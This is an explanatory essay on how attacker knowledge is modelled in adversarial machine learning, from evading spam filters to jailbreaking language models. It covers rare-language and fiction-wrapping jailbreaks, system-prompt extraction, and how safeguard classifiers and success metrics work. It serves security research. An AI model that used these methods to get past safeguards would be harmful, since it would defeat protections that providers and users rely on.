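# What attackers know: from perfect knowledge to black-box access, in spam filters and in language models

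## Attacks on learned filters and on language models

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. The field developed around email spam. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to work from 2004 onwards, which showed that a few changes to a spam message could fool a simple statistical filter and leave the message readable. Around 2014, a second group of researchers found the same weakness in neural networks that recognise images. Today much of the work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In all three settings, what an attacker can do depends a good deal on what they know about the target, meaning the model or system under attack.

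### A spam filter and a spammer

The simplest learned filter adds up numbers assigned to the words in an email. In an example from the University of Idaho's *Lecture 11 AML in Spam Filtering, URL Detection, Cyber Physical Systems* (2023), "cheap" counts 1.0 towards spam and "mortgage" counts 1.5, so an email containing both scores 2.5. The filter treats anything above 1.0 as spam, so the email goes to the junk folder. The words are features, the properties of an input that the filter measures. The numbers assigned to them are weights, and the cut-off of 1.0 is the threshold.

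Nobody sets the weights by hand. They come from training data, in this case messages that people have already marked as spam or as legitimate. In a naive Bayes filter, long the most popular kind, the weight of a word is the logarithm of a ratio:

weight(word) = log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ]

A word that turns up more often in spam gets a positive weight, and a word that turns up more often in legitimate mail gets a negative one. The negative weights are what a spammer wants. Suppose "meeting" has a weight of −1.0 and "attached" a weight of −0.8. A spammer who adds both words to the mortgage email brings its score down from 2.5 to 0.7, under the threshold, and the recipient still reads about cheap mortgages. Biggio and Roli call this evasion: the attacker alters an input so that an already trained classifier gets it wrong. (Tampering with the training data itself is a separate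 kind of attack, called poisoning.)

But the spammer has to find out which words are good. Lowd and Meek measured how hard this is in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Each filter had just under 290,000 features. One was a naive Bayes filter and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which also consists of weights and a threshold but sets its weights by a different criterion. They then estimated how many added words it would take to get half of the blocked spam through.

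Their first attacker has no access to the filter and has to guess which words will help spam get through. Adding random dictionary words was counterproductive, because spammers had been padding their mail with random words for some time and these had become a mild sign of spam. Common English words helped, but with most word lists it took more than 1,000 of them. The attacker did better by comparing a public archive of spam with a public collection of ordinary English and picking words that were frequent in the English relative to the spam. With the right English collection, 112 such words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against the maximum entropy filter.

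That last method is almost the same as the naive Bayes formula. Lowd and Meek point out that an attacker who had the filter's exact training data and configuration could use it to work out the filter's exact weights. Public data give only an approximation, sometimes a poor one. The collection of English text that worked best against one filter worked worst against the other.

A second attacker can send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. This attacker needs a dictionary and a pair of messages to start from, but no statistics about anyone's mail. Thirty words are then enough against either filter, though the attacker must send a large number of test messages.

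### Goal, knowledge and capability

Security researchers write assumptions of this kind down in a threat model. Biggio and Roli's has three parts:

- The attacker's goal. The spammer wants particular messages to get past a filter that otherwise keeps working. Another attacker might want to make the filter useless to everyone, or to extract private information from it.
- The attacker's knowledge of the target, which can cover its training data, features, learning algorithm and parameters.
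- The attacker's capability, meaning what the attacker can change and within what limits. A spammer can add words to an email but usually can't edit the filter's training data, and the email still has to sell mortgages.

One line of mathematics holds the three together. For a single message x, it reads:

x* = the x′ in Φ(x) that maximises A(x′, θ)

Φ(x) is the set of altered messages within the attacker's capability, θ is what the attacker knows, and A measures how well an altered message serves the goal. The attacker picks the message in Φ(x) with the highest A, given θ. If θ is very inaccurate, a message that the attacker rates highly may still go to the junk folder.

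NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It lists query access, the ability to send inputs (queries) to the target and receive its answers, under capabilities. That is reasonable, but enough queries can also make up for much of what an attacker doesn't know, and the second spammer used them this way. From here on, the subject is knowledge and the queries that can replace it. Goals and capabilities are included where they affect how well queries can replace knowledge.

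### What a language model computes

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For every token in the vocabulary it computes the probability that this token comes next. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write the computation as

f(p) = softmax(W · g(p))

Here p is the text so far. The function g, which makes up most of the model, turns p into a list of h numbers. The matrix W turns that list into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. In Meta's LLaMA models of 2023, h ranged from 4,096 to 8,192 depending on the model's size, and the vocabulary had 32,000 tokens. To write an answer, the software picks a token according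 to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. The pick usually involves chance, so the same request can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary.

In the last step, each logit is a weighted sum of features, just as the spam score was. The spammer could read the filter's features directly from the message because they were words. But the language model's features, the h numbers, come out of a long computation whose parameters are set by training, and no engineer chose what these numbers stand for.

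People usually call all these parameters the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how the weights get their values. Pretraining on a vast body of text produces a base model, which is good at continuing almost any sort of text, including harmful text. Alignment training follows, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The model learns at this stage, among other things, to refuse requests such as those for bomb-making instructions.

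Models available to the public often have other software around them. The operator can place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, ahead of whatever the user writes. Many operators also run safeguard classifiers, separate models that check inputs or outputs and block what looks harmful. These classifiers descend directly from spam filters. An attacker may have to get past a classifier that checks the input, then the model's own tendency to refuse, then another classifier that checks the output.

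### Models behind an API and models anyone can download

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access that developers give to their models, from no outside use at all to fully public weights, code and training data. Two arrangements matter most for what an attacker can see. An API-served model stays on its provider's computers, and users can only send it requests through an application programming interface (API). An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download and run.

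The user of an API-served model sees the text of the answer and sometimes a little more. In early 2024, Carlini and colleagues found that many APIs also returned log-probabilities (logarithms of the next-token probabilities) for the few most likely tokens. They knew of no production service that returned all the logits. Even from the partial numbers, the team could reconstruct more than the providers had meant to reveal, and OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after the team reported this. The user can't see the weights, and usually can't see the system prompt or how any safeguard classifier works. The provider can log the user's requests and flag suspicious ones.

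Someone who has downloaded a model can see every logit and intermediate value, and can compute how each small change to the input would shift the output. They can also change the system prompt, leave out the safeguard classifiers, or retrain the model until it stops refusing, all without a provider there to notice. This is largely why *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the attack surface of open-weight models as larger than that of closed ones, and their defences as less well studied. But most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code, so even this attacker lacks some of the knowledge on Biggio and Roli's list.

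The best open-weight models are also close in ability to the best closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts them less than a year behind, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts them only several months behind. So an attacker who can't inspect a leading model served through an API can still inspect one that is not much weaker. Whether this helps the attacker depends on how far findings about one model carry over to another.

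### Jailbreaks and the attack success rate

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce what its alignment training or safeguards should prevent. It is the counterpart of evading a spam filter, but success is harder to recognise. Spam succeeds if it reaches the inbox, but a language model can answer without refusing and still give the attacker nothing useful, because the answer rambles or addresses a different question. Researchers therefore use what they call a judge to decide whether the attack worked. The judge can be a person, a list of refusal phrases, or another language model.

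The standard measure is the attack success rate: the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, define it for n requests, with at most K answers to each:

ASR = (1/n) × the number of requests qᵢ for which J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for at least one t ≤ K

J is the judge, and yᵢₜ is the model's answer to request i on attempt t. The name is slightly misleading, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, because the rate counts requests and not how many attacks each one took. An attack that first works on the hundredth try scores the same as one that works immediately.

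Both J and K can greatly change the result. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight jailbreak methods on three small open-weight models, two of them from 2023, with 50 harmful requests per model. One method, which requires no knowledge of the target beyond the text it outputs, translates the request into a language that is rare online and translates the answer back. For this method, a judge that only checked for refusal phrases counted 144 successes out of 150, or 96.0%, while a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was counted 4, or 2.7%. When the researchers read a set of 50 answers from one of the models, they found that 31 were only the request translated back into English.

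For another method, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, a third judge found no successes and the scoring judge found 56 out of 150, so we can't assume that the second judge is simply stricter and better. The study had no independent labels for the individual answers, so it can't show which judge was wrong, or how often.

The number of attempts matters through simple arithmetic. If each try works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

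1 − (1 − p)^K

An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues reexamined a published comparison in which one attack on a Llama 2 model had beaten another by 89% to 31%. The winning attack had 392 answers per request to choose from, while the other had one. With 392 tries, any attack that works 1% of the time would succeed on 98% of requests. They also sent 160 plain requests, without a jailbreak, to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests got at least one answer that the judge scored as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, under a somewhat different judge. This result needs some caution because many of the 160 requests were hardly harmful, and the earlier study had found that 31% of them succeeded on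 a single plain try. Still, a sophisticated attack has little demonstrated value if it doesn't clearly do better than repeating the plain request.

The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time when given 10 attempts. This headline figure would also be close to meaningless without the number of attempts. That number matters even more when comparing attackers by what they know, because an attacker who knows little but has many tries can have a higher success rate than a well-informed one with a single try.

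### Old descriptions, new targets

The usual descriptions of attackers come from work on classifiers that each had one task. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that a general-purpose language model has no single well-defined task to secure, which makes the field's problems less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. It is also harder to list what an attacker might know. A spam filter's features were obvious, but a chatbot's are not, and the target may be several models at once, some of them invisible from outside. The old categories are an awkward fit for someone who has an open model's weights but none of its training data, or someone who has never seen a closed model's weights but has a closely related model. It is unclear whether descriptions of attackers made for small classifiers still distinguish who can do what.

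## The parts of attacker knowledge and the levels built from them

Researchers argued about what attackers know for about ten years before anyone set out the possibilities systematically. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game in which the spammer knows the filter perfectly. A year later, Lowd and Meek called that assumption unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* and studied a spammer who has to learn about the filter by sending it messages. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues began classifying attacks by whether the attacker tampers with the training data, what kind of harm the attack does and how specific its aim is, but not by what the attacker knows.

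Biggio, Fumera and Roli observed in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017, first published in April 2014) that earlier work had discussed the attacker's knowledge only qualitatively, mostly one application at a time. They proposed listing the components of a classifier and asking whether the attacker knows each one. Biggio, Roli and their co-authors have used versions of that list ever since, but differences between the versions affect which attackers count as the same.

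### The knowledge tuple

The version that Biggio and Roli gave in December 2017 has four parts, which they write as a tuple (an ordered list):

θ = (D, X, f, w)

This is the θ that stood for the attacker's knowledge in the formula for the best attack. Lowd and Meek's naive Bayes filter shows what goes into it:

- D is the training data, here the labelled Hotmail messages.
- X is the feature set, here words and properties of message headers that occurred at least 10 times in the training data.
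- f is the learning algorithm, along with the objective that training optimises. Naive Bayes looks for the weights that make the training data most likely. Many other algorithms minimise the number or size of the errors on the training data, plus a penalty against fitting those data too closely.
- w is the set of trained parameters, here the weights and the threshold. Biggio and Roli also include hyperparameters, the settings that the designer chooses before training.

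A hat marks a part that the attacker has only estimated. If the spammer collects mail to stand in for the Hotmail messages, that collection is D̂, and the weights trained on it are ŵ.

The four parts overlap. A spammer with D, X and the exact configuration of a naive Bayes filter can compute w. Biggio and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that a spammer who already has X, w and the form of the filter learns nothing more from D that would help with evasion. So how much a missing part matters, if at all, depends on what else the attacker has.

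### Four levels for one spam filter

Biggio and Roli derive four levels of knowledge from the tuple. Applied to the Hotmail filter, they look like this:

| Level | Tuple | What the spammer has |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge (white-box) | (D, X, f, w) | The Hotmail messages, the feature list, the training method and every weight |
| Limited knowledge with surrogate data (gray-box) | (D̂, X, f, ŵ) | The feature list and the training method, but other mail to train on |
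| Limited knowledge with a surrogate learner (gray-box) | (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) | The feature list and other mail, with a guess at the training method |
| Zero knowledge (black-box) | (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) | Guesses at all four parts, and the filter's answers to test messages |

With perfect knowledge the spammer can simply calculate the best attack. Biggio and colleagues did this in their 2014 paper for filters that add up weights. Let xᵢ be 1 if word i is in the message and 0 if it isn't, and let the spammer change at most n words. The best altered message x′ is the one that solves

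minimise Σ wᵢx′ᵢ, subject to Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ n

The best attack starts with the words whose weights are largest in either direction, adding the good ones and disguising the bad ones until all n changes are used. The researchers trained eight such filters on 10,000 emails and applied this attack to the spam among the next 10,000. All of the spam got through with 30 to 50 changed words, depending on the filter. A designer can use a result like this as a worst case, since no spammer with the same n could do better.

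With limited knowledge, the attacker trains a surrogate, a model to attack in place of the target, and hopes that what fools the surrogate also fools the target. The hat on f is a little misleading here, because Biggio and Roli also use it for an attacker who knows the learning algorithm but finds it too hard to optimise against, and so attacks a more convenient model. In that case f̂ stands for what the attacker works with rather than what the attacker knows.

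Papers also use the same name for different levels of knowledge. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) gives the attacker with a surrogate learner the real training data, so the tuple is (D, X, f̂, ŵ) in the notation above. A few months later Biggio and Roli, who had both co-written that paper, used the same name for an attacker without the data. A spammer at this level would have the Hotmail messages under the first definition but would have to find substitutes for them under the second.

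Some attackers fall between the levels. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) describes one who has only (D̂, X) and trains no surrogate. The target is Drebin, which detects malicious Android apps and also works by adding up weights. The attacker estimates each feature's weight as the share of malicious apps that have the feature minus the share of harmless apps that do. Lowd and Meek's spammer did something similar by comparing a spam archive with ordinary English. With the least suitable English collection, the spammer needed 257 words to get past the naive Bayes filter and 735 to get past the maximum entropy filter. The method resembles naive Bayes, so a wrong guess about f may explain part of the gap. But the two filters also differ in how extreme their weights are, and one of the four collections worked better against the maximum entropy filter.

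The attacker knows the feature list until the last level, but loses knowledge of the training data and the algorithm earlier. This order comes from a convention about what designers should rely on keeping secret. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, explain that researchers often assume the attacker knows at least the algorithm and the features, because security that depends on unjustified secrets can fail catastrophically. The order doesn't imply that features are the easiest part to find out, or the least useful.

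### The fifth element

The tuple was once based on a longer list of five elements of knowledge, which appears in both the 2014 paper and the chapter on support vector machines, classifiers that keep their boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The fifth element is feedback from the classifier, such as the labels it assigns to samples that the attacker submits. The chapter treats an attacker who knows the learning algorithm and receives such feedback as more realistic than one with perfect knowledge. It describes how the attacker can train a surrogate on the labels or use the feedback to search directly for an input that gets through.

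Later versions of the notation had no symbol for feedback. In April 2017 Demontis and colleagues wrote the tuple with three parts, (D, X, f), and mentioned feedback in one sentence of the accompanying text. That August, Muñoz-González and colleagues split off w as a fourth part and didn't mention feedback in their account of the attacker's knowledge. Biggio and Roli brought feedback back, but only in the text, where they wrote that a limited-knowledge attacker may have it and a zero-knowledge attacker relies on it.

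There is a reasonable case for leaving feedback out, because it is a way of learning facts about the target, while the other four elements are those facts. Whatever the attacker learns from feedback could be represented as a better ŵ, and an attacker with perfect knowledge doesn't need it.

But the tuple records only that ŵ is an estimate, not how good it is. An attacker who uses feedback to search directly may never estimate w. Attackers in very different positions can therefore get the same tuple. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker with (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) who can't query the target, and calls this black-box. Biggio and Roli give the same tuple to an attacker with a surrogate learner, who may be able to query, and reserve "black-box" for an attacker who certainly can. Comparing the two papers by tuple would equate an attacker who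 can't query with one who may be able to. Comparing them by the term "black-box" would be more misleading, because it would equate an attacker who can't query with one who certainly can.

The four parts leave out access to the filter's answers, which can matter a lot. Judged by those parts alone, Lowd and Meek's spammer with the spam archive knows more than the one with only a dictionary and two starting messages. Yet the second spammer needed far fewer added words because it could use the filter's answers. Adding a fifth symbol for this access would not be enough by itself, because it would also have to cover how many answers the attacker gets and whether each is a bare label or a score. Without the symbol, though, it is easy to forget to ask about access at all.

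### Knowledge, capability and the FAIL model

Biggio and Roli classify the ability to change a feature as capability, separate from knowledge of the feature. An attacker facing Drebin, for example, may know the exact weight of every feature and still be unable to remove a permission that the malicious app needs to work. Adding features is easier, since the attacker can insert code that never runs.

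Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, put knowledge and capability in one scheme while keeping them apart. The letters of their FAIL model stand for four dimensions:

- Features: which features can the attacker read, and are their exact values available?
- Algorithms: does the attacker know the type of algorithm, how it was trained and its parameters?
- Instances: how much of the training set does the attacker have, and is it enough to train a good surrogate?
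- Leverage: which features can the attacker change, and what side effects do the changes have?

The first three dimensions describe knowledge and the last describes capability. FAIL is coarser than the tuple in one place, because it puts f and w under a single heading. Its advantage is that it allows partial knowledge of features and training data, which the tuple treats as either known or estimated. An attacker can have 60% of them, for example, and an experimenter can vary the percentage. FAIL treats queries as a budget, one of the constraints on the attack, while the 2014 list puts them under knowledge and NIST puts them under capabilities.

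Suciu and colleagues tested this on a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. They used an existing attack that changes the pixels that do most to push the network towards a chosen wrong answer. In each experiment they made 100 attempts and recorded how many worked on the attacker's own model and how many on the target. The attacker got no feedback from the target.

| The attacker's position | Success on own model | Success on target |
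|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 80% | 80% |
| 32% of the features missing | 67% | 3% |
| 62% of the features missing | 86% | 7% |
| Surrogate with one hidden layer fewer | 99% | 10% |
| Surrogate with narrower layers | 82% | 20% |
| 30% of the training set missing | 93% | 18% |
| Perfect knowledge, can change 18% of the image | 80% | 4% |
| Perfect knowledge, can change 41% of the image | 80% | 34% |
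| Perfect knowledge, can change 62% of the image | 80% | 80% |

The last three rows most clearly support treating capability separately from knowledge. An attacker who knew everything but could change only a small part of the image did about as badly as one who couldn't see the image's edges.

The row for missing training data is harder to interpret because this attacker lacked both 30% of the data and the exact parameters, having had to train a surrogate. The attacker lost most of their success, but the table has no row where only the parameters are missing. I think losing the parameters probably accounts for much of the fall to around 20%, and missing features then reduce success a good deal further.

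The same researchers also tested a poisoning attack, designed to make the classifier get one chosen input wrong. Against Drebin, it succeeded 50% of the time with perfect knowledge. It still succeeded 33% to 35% of the time when the attacker had the wrong learning algorithm or the wrong settings, but only 12% of the time when the attacker knew 60% of the features, and 3% when the attacker knew 20%. So for Drebin, the attack suffered most from losing knowledge of the features, which Biggio and Roli's levels take away last. Hiding features had much less effect on the attack against a network that classifies photographs. It succeeded 70% of the time with perfect knowledge, 63% with 39% of the features hidden, and 71% with 66% hidden.

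That experiment also showed a limit to perfect knowledge. With full information, the attacker's method worked on 78% of the photographs when tested on their own copy of the network, but on only 70% when used against the target. Suciu and colleagues traced the difference to randomness in the training software, which processes examples in a varying order, so D, X and f don't quite determine w for a neural network.

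### Whether zero knowledge is ever zero

At the lowest level, Biggio and Roli put a hat on every part rather than leave the tuple empty. They were responding to claims that an attacker can succeed just by querying the target, without any substantial knowledge of the features, algorithm or training data. They argue that such an attacker always knows more than that. Anyone attacking a classifier knows what it is for, and therefore what kind of data it was trained on. A network that tells animals apart, for example, must have been trained on pictures of animals. The attacker must also have some idea of the features, because a change that affects no feature can't affect the classifier's answer, and then the attacker learns nothing from the queries. If a malware detector uses what programs do when they run, for instance, adding code that never runs won't change its answer.

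The premise about purpose is safe for a spam filter or any other classifier with an obvious job. But an attacker doesn't have to use what they know. In their work on Drebin, Demontis and colleagues use an empty tuple θ for two attackers, neither of whom adapts the malware to the detector. One releases it unchanged, and the other runs it through a commercial tool that developers use to protect ordinary apps from copying and inspection. Biggio and Roli's argument applies to attackers who do adapt. This is narrower than the claim that an attacker's knowledge is "never zero", but it includes everyone who learns from queries.

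The premise about features is logically sound, but it shows only that the attacker needs this knowledge at some point. An attacker who tries many kinds of changes and watches the system's answers could start without it. Biggio and Roli allow for this when they write that the attacker knows "or has to get to know" the kind of features.

Such rough knowledge of the features seems to help attackers little by itself but a lot in combination with queries. Biggio and Roli find their point most evident for images, where everyone knows that the features are pixels. The attackers in the digit experiment knew this too, and even had 68% of the pixels, yet their attack succeeded only 3% of the time. It worked 67% of the time on their own model, so they could not have noticed the gap without feedback. In Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning*, where the spammer could query the filter, lists of only 1,000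 words did almost as well as a list of 23,000 English words.

The same is largely true of the training data. The spammer who added random dictionary words knew that the filter used words and had learned from email, but not which words set legitimate mail apart, and the added words made the spam easier to catch. Public collections of English could supply some of the right words for Lowd and Meek's filters because those filters had learned from the mail of many users. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a filter design that makes such words harder to find. The filter trusts a word only if an attacker is unlikely to guess whether a particular person uses it, and treats common words as neutral. A spammer may know that such a filter learned from one person's inbox without knowing that its owner writes mostly about beekeeping.

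## What the parts of knowledge correspond to in a language model

A spam filter has one training set, one list of features, one training method and one set of weights, but a chatbot can have several of each. Its developer trains the model in stages on different data, and the company that offers the chatbot often adds safeguard classifiers with their own training data and weights. An attacker can know some of these and not others, so each part of the tuple (D, X, f, w) needs to be broken down further.

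Developers differ in how much they publish. The Allen Institute for AI releases its OLMo models with their weights, training data and code. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 in 2024 with a long technical paper, but not the training data. Most open-weight models are likewise released without their training data. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 without publishing its weights, training data, code, architecture or size.

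### Training data

Pretraining and reinforcement learning from human feedback use different data, and another stage often comes between them. The 2025 taxonomy from NIST gives the example of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. After pretraining, OpenAI trained the model on a much smaller set of ideal answers. OpenAI then used people's comparisons of answers to train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scored the language model's answers to a further set of prompts.

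D therefore includes the pretraining text, the ideal answers (some of which may be refusals), the comparisons and the prompts. Each safeguard classifier adds its own collection of harmful and harmless messages.

Anyone can guess that the pretraining text came largely from the web, but this doesn't help an attacker much. The refusal examples would probably help more. NIST describes a family of jailbreaks that rely on "mismatched generalization", where the model learned to understand a kind of input that its safety training didn't cover. An attacker with both the pretraining text and the refusal examples could compare them to look for such gaps. The OLMo releases make that possible. With Llama 3.1, an attacker has only Meta's description of the data, and with GPT-4 not even that, so they have to find the gaps by trying inputs.

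### Features

The closest equivalent to the spam filter's word list is whatever turns a user's message into the network's input. The tokenizer splits the message into tokens, and the chat format adds markers that separate the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the model's answers. The input also includes the system prompt, if there is one.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model needs its tokenizer and chat format, so developers publish both with the weights. OpenAI also publishes the tokenizers of many of its closed models. System prompts are more often secret. Anthropic began publishing the ones for its own Claude apps in 2024, but these don't include the prompts other companies write for products built on Claude. Attackers may still be able to extract secret prompts. NIST cites research in which a small, fixed set of queries extracted more than 60% of the system prompts for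 some combinations of model and dataset.

The system prompt fits better under X than under w, because it is input text and the operator can replace it without any training. It is an unusual feature, though, because it stays the same whatever the attacker writes, so one could also count it under w with the other fixed quantities that shape the answer.

The system prompt can greatly affect whether an attack succeeds. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested three jailbreak methods on seven open-weight models. They prepared each attack against a model in its default setting, then sent the same attack to the model under five other system prompts. These prompts gave the model a personality, such as conscientious or extraverted, and had nothing to do with safety. One attack on a small Llama 2 model succeeded 2% of the time in the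 default setting and 58% under one of the personalities, as judged by GPT-4. The success rate of another attack, on a small Llama 3.1 model, fell from 54% to as little as 2%. Harmful requests without a jailbreak never succeeded under any of the prompts.

Park and colleagues also report that in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful than the default did. If all six settings, including the default, were equally good for the attacker, the default would have the highest success rate about one time in six, and some other setting would beat it in 17 or 18 of the 21 combinations. The result therefore isn't evidence that ordinary system prompts weaken a model's defences, but the experiment does show that changing the personality can make an attack much more or much less successful. In the digit experiment by Suciu and colleagues, an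 attacker who lacked some features always did worse on the target. An attacker who doesn't know a language model's system prompt may do worse or better, and can't tell which from tests on their own copy of the model.

### Learning algorithm

In a language model, f covers the architecture, the alignment recipe, the arrangement of the safeguards and the training objective. InstructGPT's objective depended on the reward model, a trained network that OpenAI didn't release, so someone who knew every step of the recipe would still have lacked part of the objective.

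Meta's paper describes Llama 3.1's architecture and alignment method. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents about how they want their models to behave. An attacker can learn from these what the training is meant to achieve, but not how it is done.

The arrangement of the safeguards has no real counterpart in a simple spam filter. Among the options that NIST lists, an operator can:

- run classifiers on the user's message or the model's answer
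- paraphrase the message before the model receives it
- send several altered copies of the message and combine the answers
- log what users do and ban those who appear malicious

An attacker who has the exact weights but doesn't know that the operator paraphrases every message will test attacks on a different system from the one they are targeting. NIST counts knowledge of such defences as part of white-box knowledge. The tuple has no obvious place for this knowledge, though f is the least bad fit.

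### Parameters

The parameters are the weights of the language model and of every safeguard classifier, along with settings such as the score at which a classifier blocks a message. A developer can publish some of these and not others. Meta has released the safeguard classifier Llama Guard, and Google has released ShieldGemma. But a company that offers Llama 3.1 to the public can retrain a public classifier, choose its own cut-off score, or use a private classifier instead. For GPT-4, OpenAI published neither the model's weights nor those of the classifiers around it.

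### A product made of several models

The tuple first fails to fit here, because it describes knowledge of a single classifier. The attacker may have (D̂, X, f, w) for the language model, which is nearly everything, but only (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) for the filter in front of it, so no single level of knowledge describes both.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DoubtProbe*, set out one such arrangement. The service sends the user's message to the language model and to a defence at the same time, and holds back the answer until the defence has made its decision. If the defence blocks the message, the user gets a refusal instead of the answer. The attacker's chance of success is

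P(the defence passes the message and the answer is harmful)

An attack must both get a harmful answer from the model and pass the defence, so its probability of success can't be higher than the probability of either event alone. If it gets a harmful answer 90% of the time but passes the defence only 5% of the time, it succeeds at most 5% of the time. Complete knowledge of the model doesn't raise that 5% unless the model and the defence share weaknesses. They may well share some, since NIST warns that such detection systems can have correlated failures with the models they monitor.

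The arrangement also makes the answers harder to interpret, because a refusal can come from the model or from the defence, and an attacker who sees only the final result may not know which. An attacker who has a copy of the model can learn more about the defence from the same result. If the copy answers a message that the service refuses, the defence is the likely cause, although a hidden system prompt could also explain the difference.

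The defence that Yin and colleagues propose makes it even harder to separate what an attacker knows from what is secret. One half of it turns the message into a structured summary, reconstructs the message from the summary alone and checks whether anything important was lost. The other half judges the original message directly. On a set of harmful requests disguised as code or other symbolic structures, this defence cut the attack success rate from 15.2% to 0.1%. It did less well on a more general set of jailbreaks, where the rate fell from 29.3% to 10.0%. It wrongly blocked about 2% of harmless requests. The whole defence runs on an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-72B in the main tests and Llama-3.1-70B in others. An attacker who guessed the right model could download its weights but would still have to work out how the operator uses it.

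### Six hard cases

Harder cases call for the symbol that the tuple lacks, one for access to the target's answers. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks that extract information about training data, offer a neat way to write it. They give the attacker an oracle, a function that takes an input and returns the model's answer without revealing how the model produced it. One version, for a model with parameters w and a limit of N queries, is

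O(x) = the label that the model ranks highest for x, for the first N queries, and nothing after that

Another version of the oracle returns a score for every label. The oracle specifies both what an answer contains and how many answers the attacker can get.

The table below has a column for each of the four parts of the tuple and one for these answers. "Known" means that the attacker has the thing itself, "estimated" means that the attacker has a substitute for it, and "unknown" means that the attacker has neither. The open-weight model in the first row is one like Llama 3.1, with a published recipe but unpublished data.

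| Situation | Training data (D) | Features (X) | Algorithm (f) | Parameters (w) | Answers from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model behind a secret filter: the model | Estimated | Known, except any system prompt | Known | Known | Those that the filter lets through |
| The same product: the filter | Estimated | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Refusals that may be the model's |
| Closed model fine-tuned from a known public base | Estimated for the base, unknown for the fine-tuning | Tokenizer known, system prompt unknown | Architecture known, fine-tuning method unknown | Estimated | Text |
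| API that returns token probabilities | Estimated | Estimated | Unknown | Unknown | Text and probabilities |
| Attacker with a rival's open model who never queries the target | Estimated | Estimated | Estimated | Estimated | None |
| Attacker whose own model trained on the target's answers | Estimated | Estimated | Estimated | Estimated | Text collected earlier |
| Service that changes weekly without notice | Estimated for a past version | Estimated for a past version | Estimated for a past version | Estimated for a past version | Text from the current version |

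The closed model with a public base shows that "estimated" entries can differ widely in quality. An attacker who knows the base has the same starting point the company used for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on new data. That starting point may be far closer to w than anything the attacker could train from scratch, but both would be ŵ in the tuple. Salem and colleagues give knowledge of the base as an example of grey-box access. If the company also keeps the base secret, the attacker first has to guess it, and the "known" entries in that row become "estimated".

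Token probabilities don't change the first four entries, so an attacker who gets them starts with the same knowledge of the target as one who gets only text. At the start, the two attackers differ only in the answers they receive. The probabilities may improve an attacker's knowledge later, as when Carlini and colleagues reconstructed part of the weights of commercial models.

The two attackers with models of their own have identical tuples, because the tuple describes only what an attacker knows about the target. One of them has a rival company's model and knows everything about it, but this gives the attacker knowledge of the target only where the two models are the same. How far attacks carry over from one model to another has to be measured by experiment.

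The other attacker's model has learned from the target directly. Biggio and Roli allow for such training, but their notation doesn't distinguish it from training without the target's answers. The attacker may not even need to query the target. Vicuna, one of the models that Park's team tested, is a Llama model fine-tuned on conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online.

Salem and colleagues point out that an attacker who steals a model moves from black-box to white-box access. But a model trained to write like the target is not a stolen copy in that sense. Its weights are different, and its training data shows how the target handles harmful requests only if the collected conversations included some. The right entry is therefore "estimated", even if the estimate is good.

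The scheme assumes that there is one target to know, and the service that changes every week breaks that assumption. Even an insider who copied every weight would have perfect knowledge only until the next update. The oracle above answers from fixed parameters, but an attacker who queries this service for three weeks will collect answers from several versions and may treat them as answers from one. The weights don't have to change, since Park's results show that a new system prompt can be enough. Each part of the tuple could include a date, but an attacker who gets no notice of updates wouldn't know which date to use.

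The four parts describe what an attacker knows reasonably well when the attacker has the weights or knows where they came from. In the other cases, most of the useful information is in the last column or in how good the estimates are.

### NIST's categories and the meaning of "gray-box"

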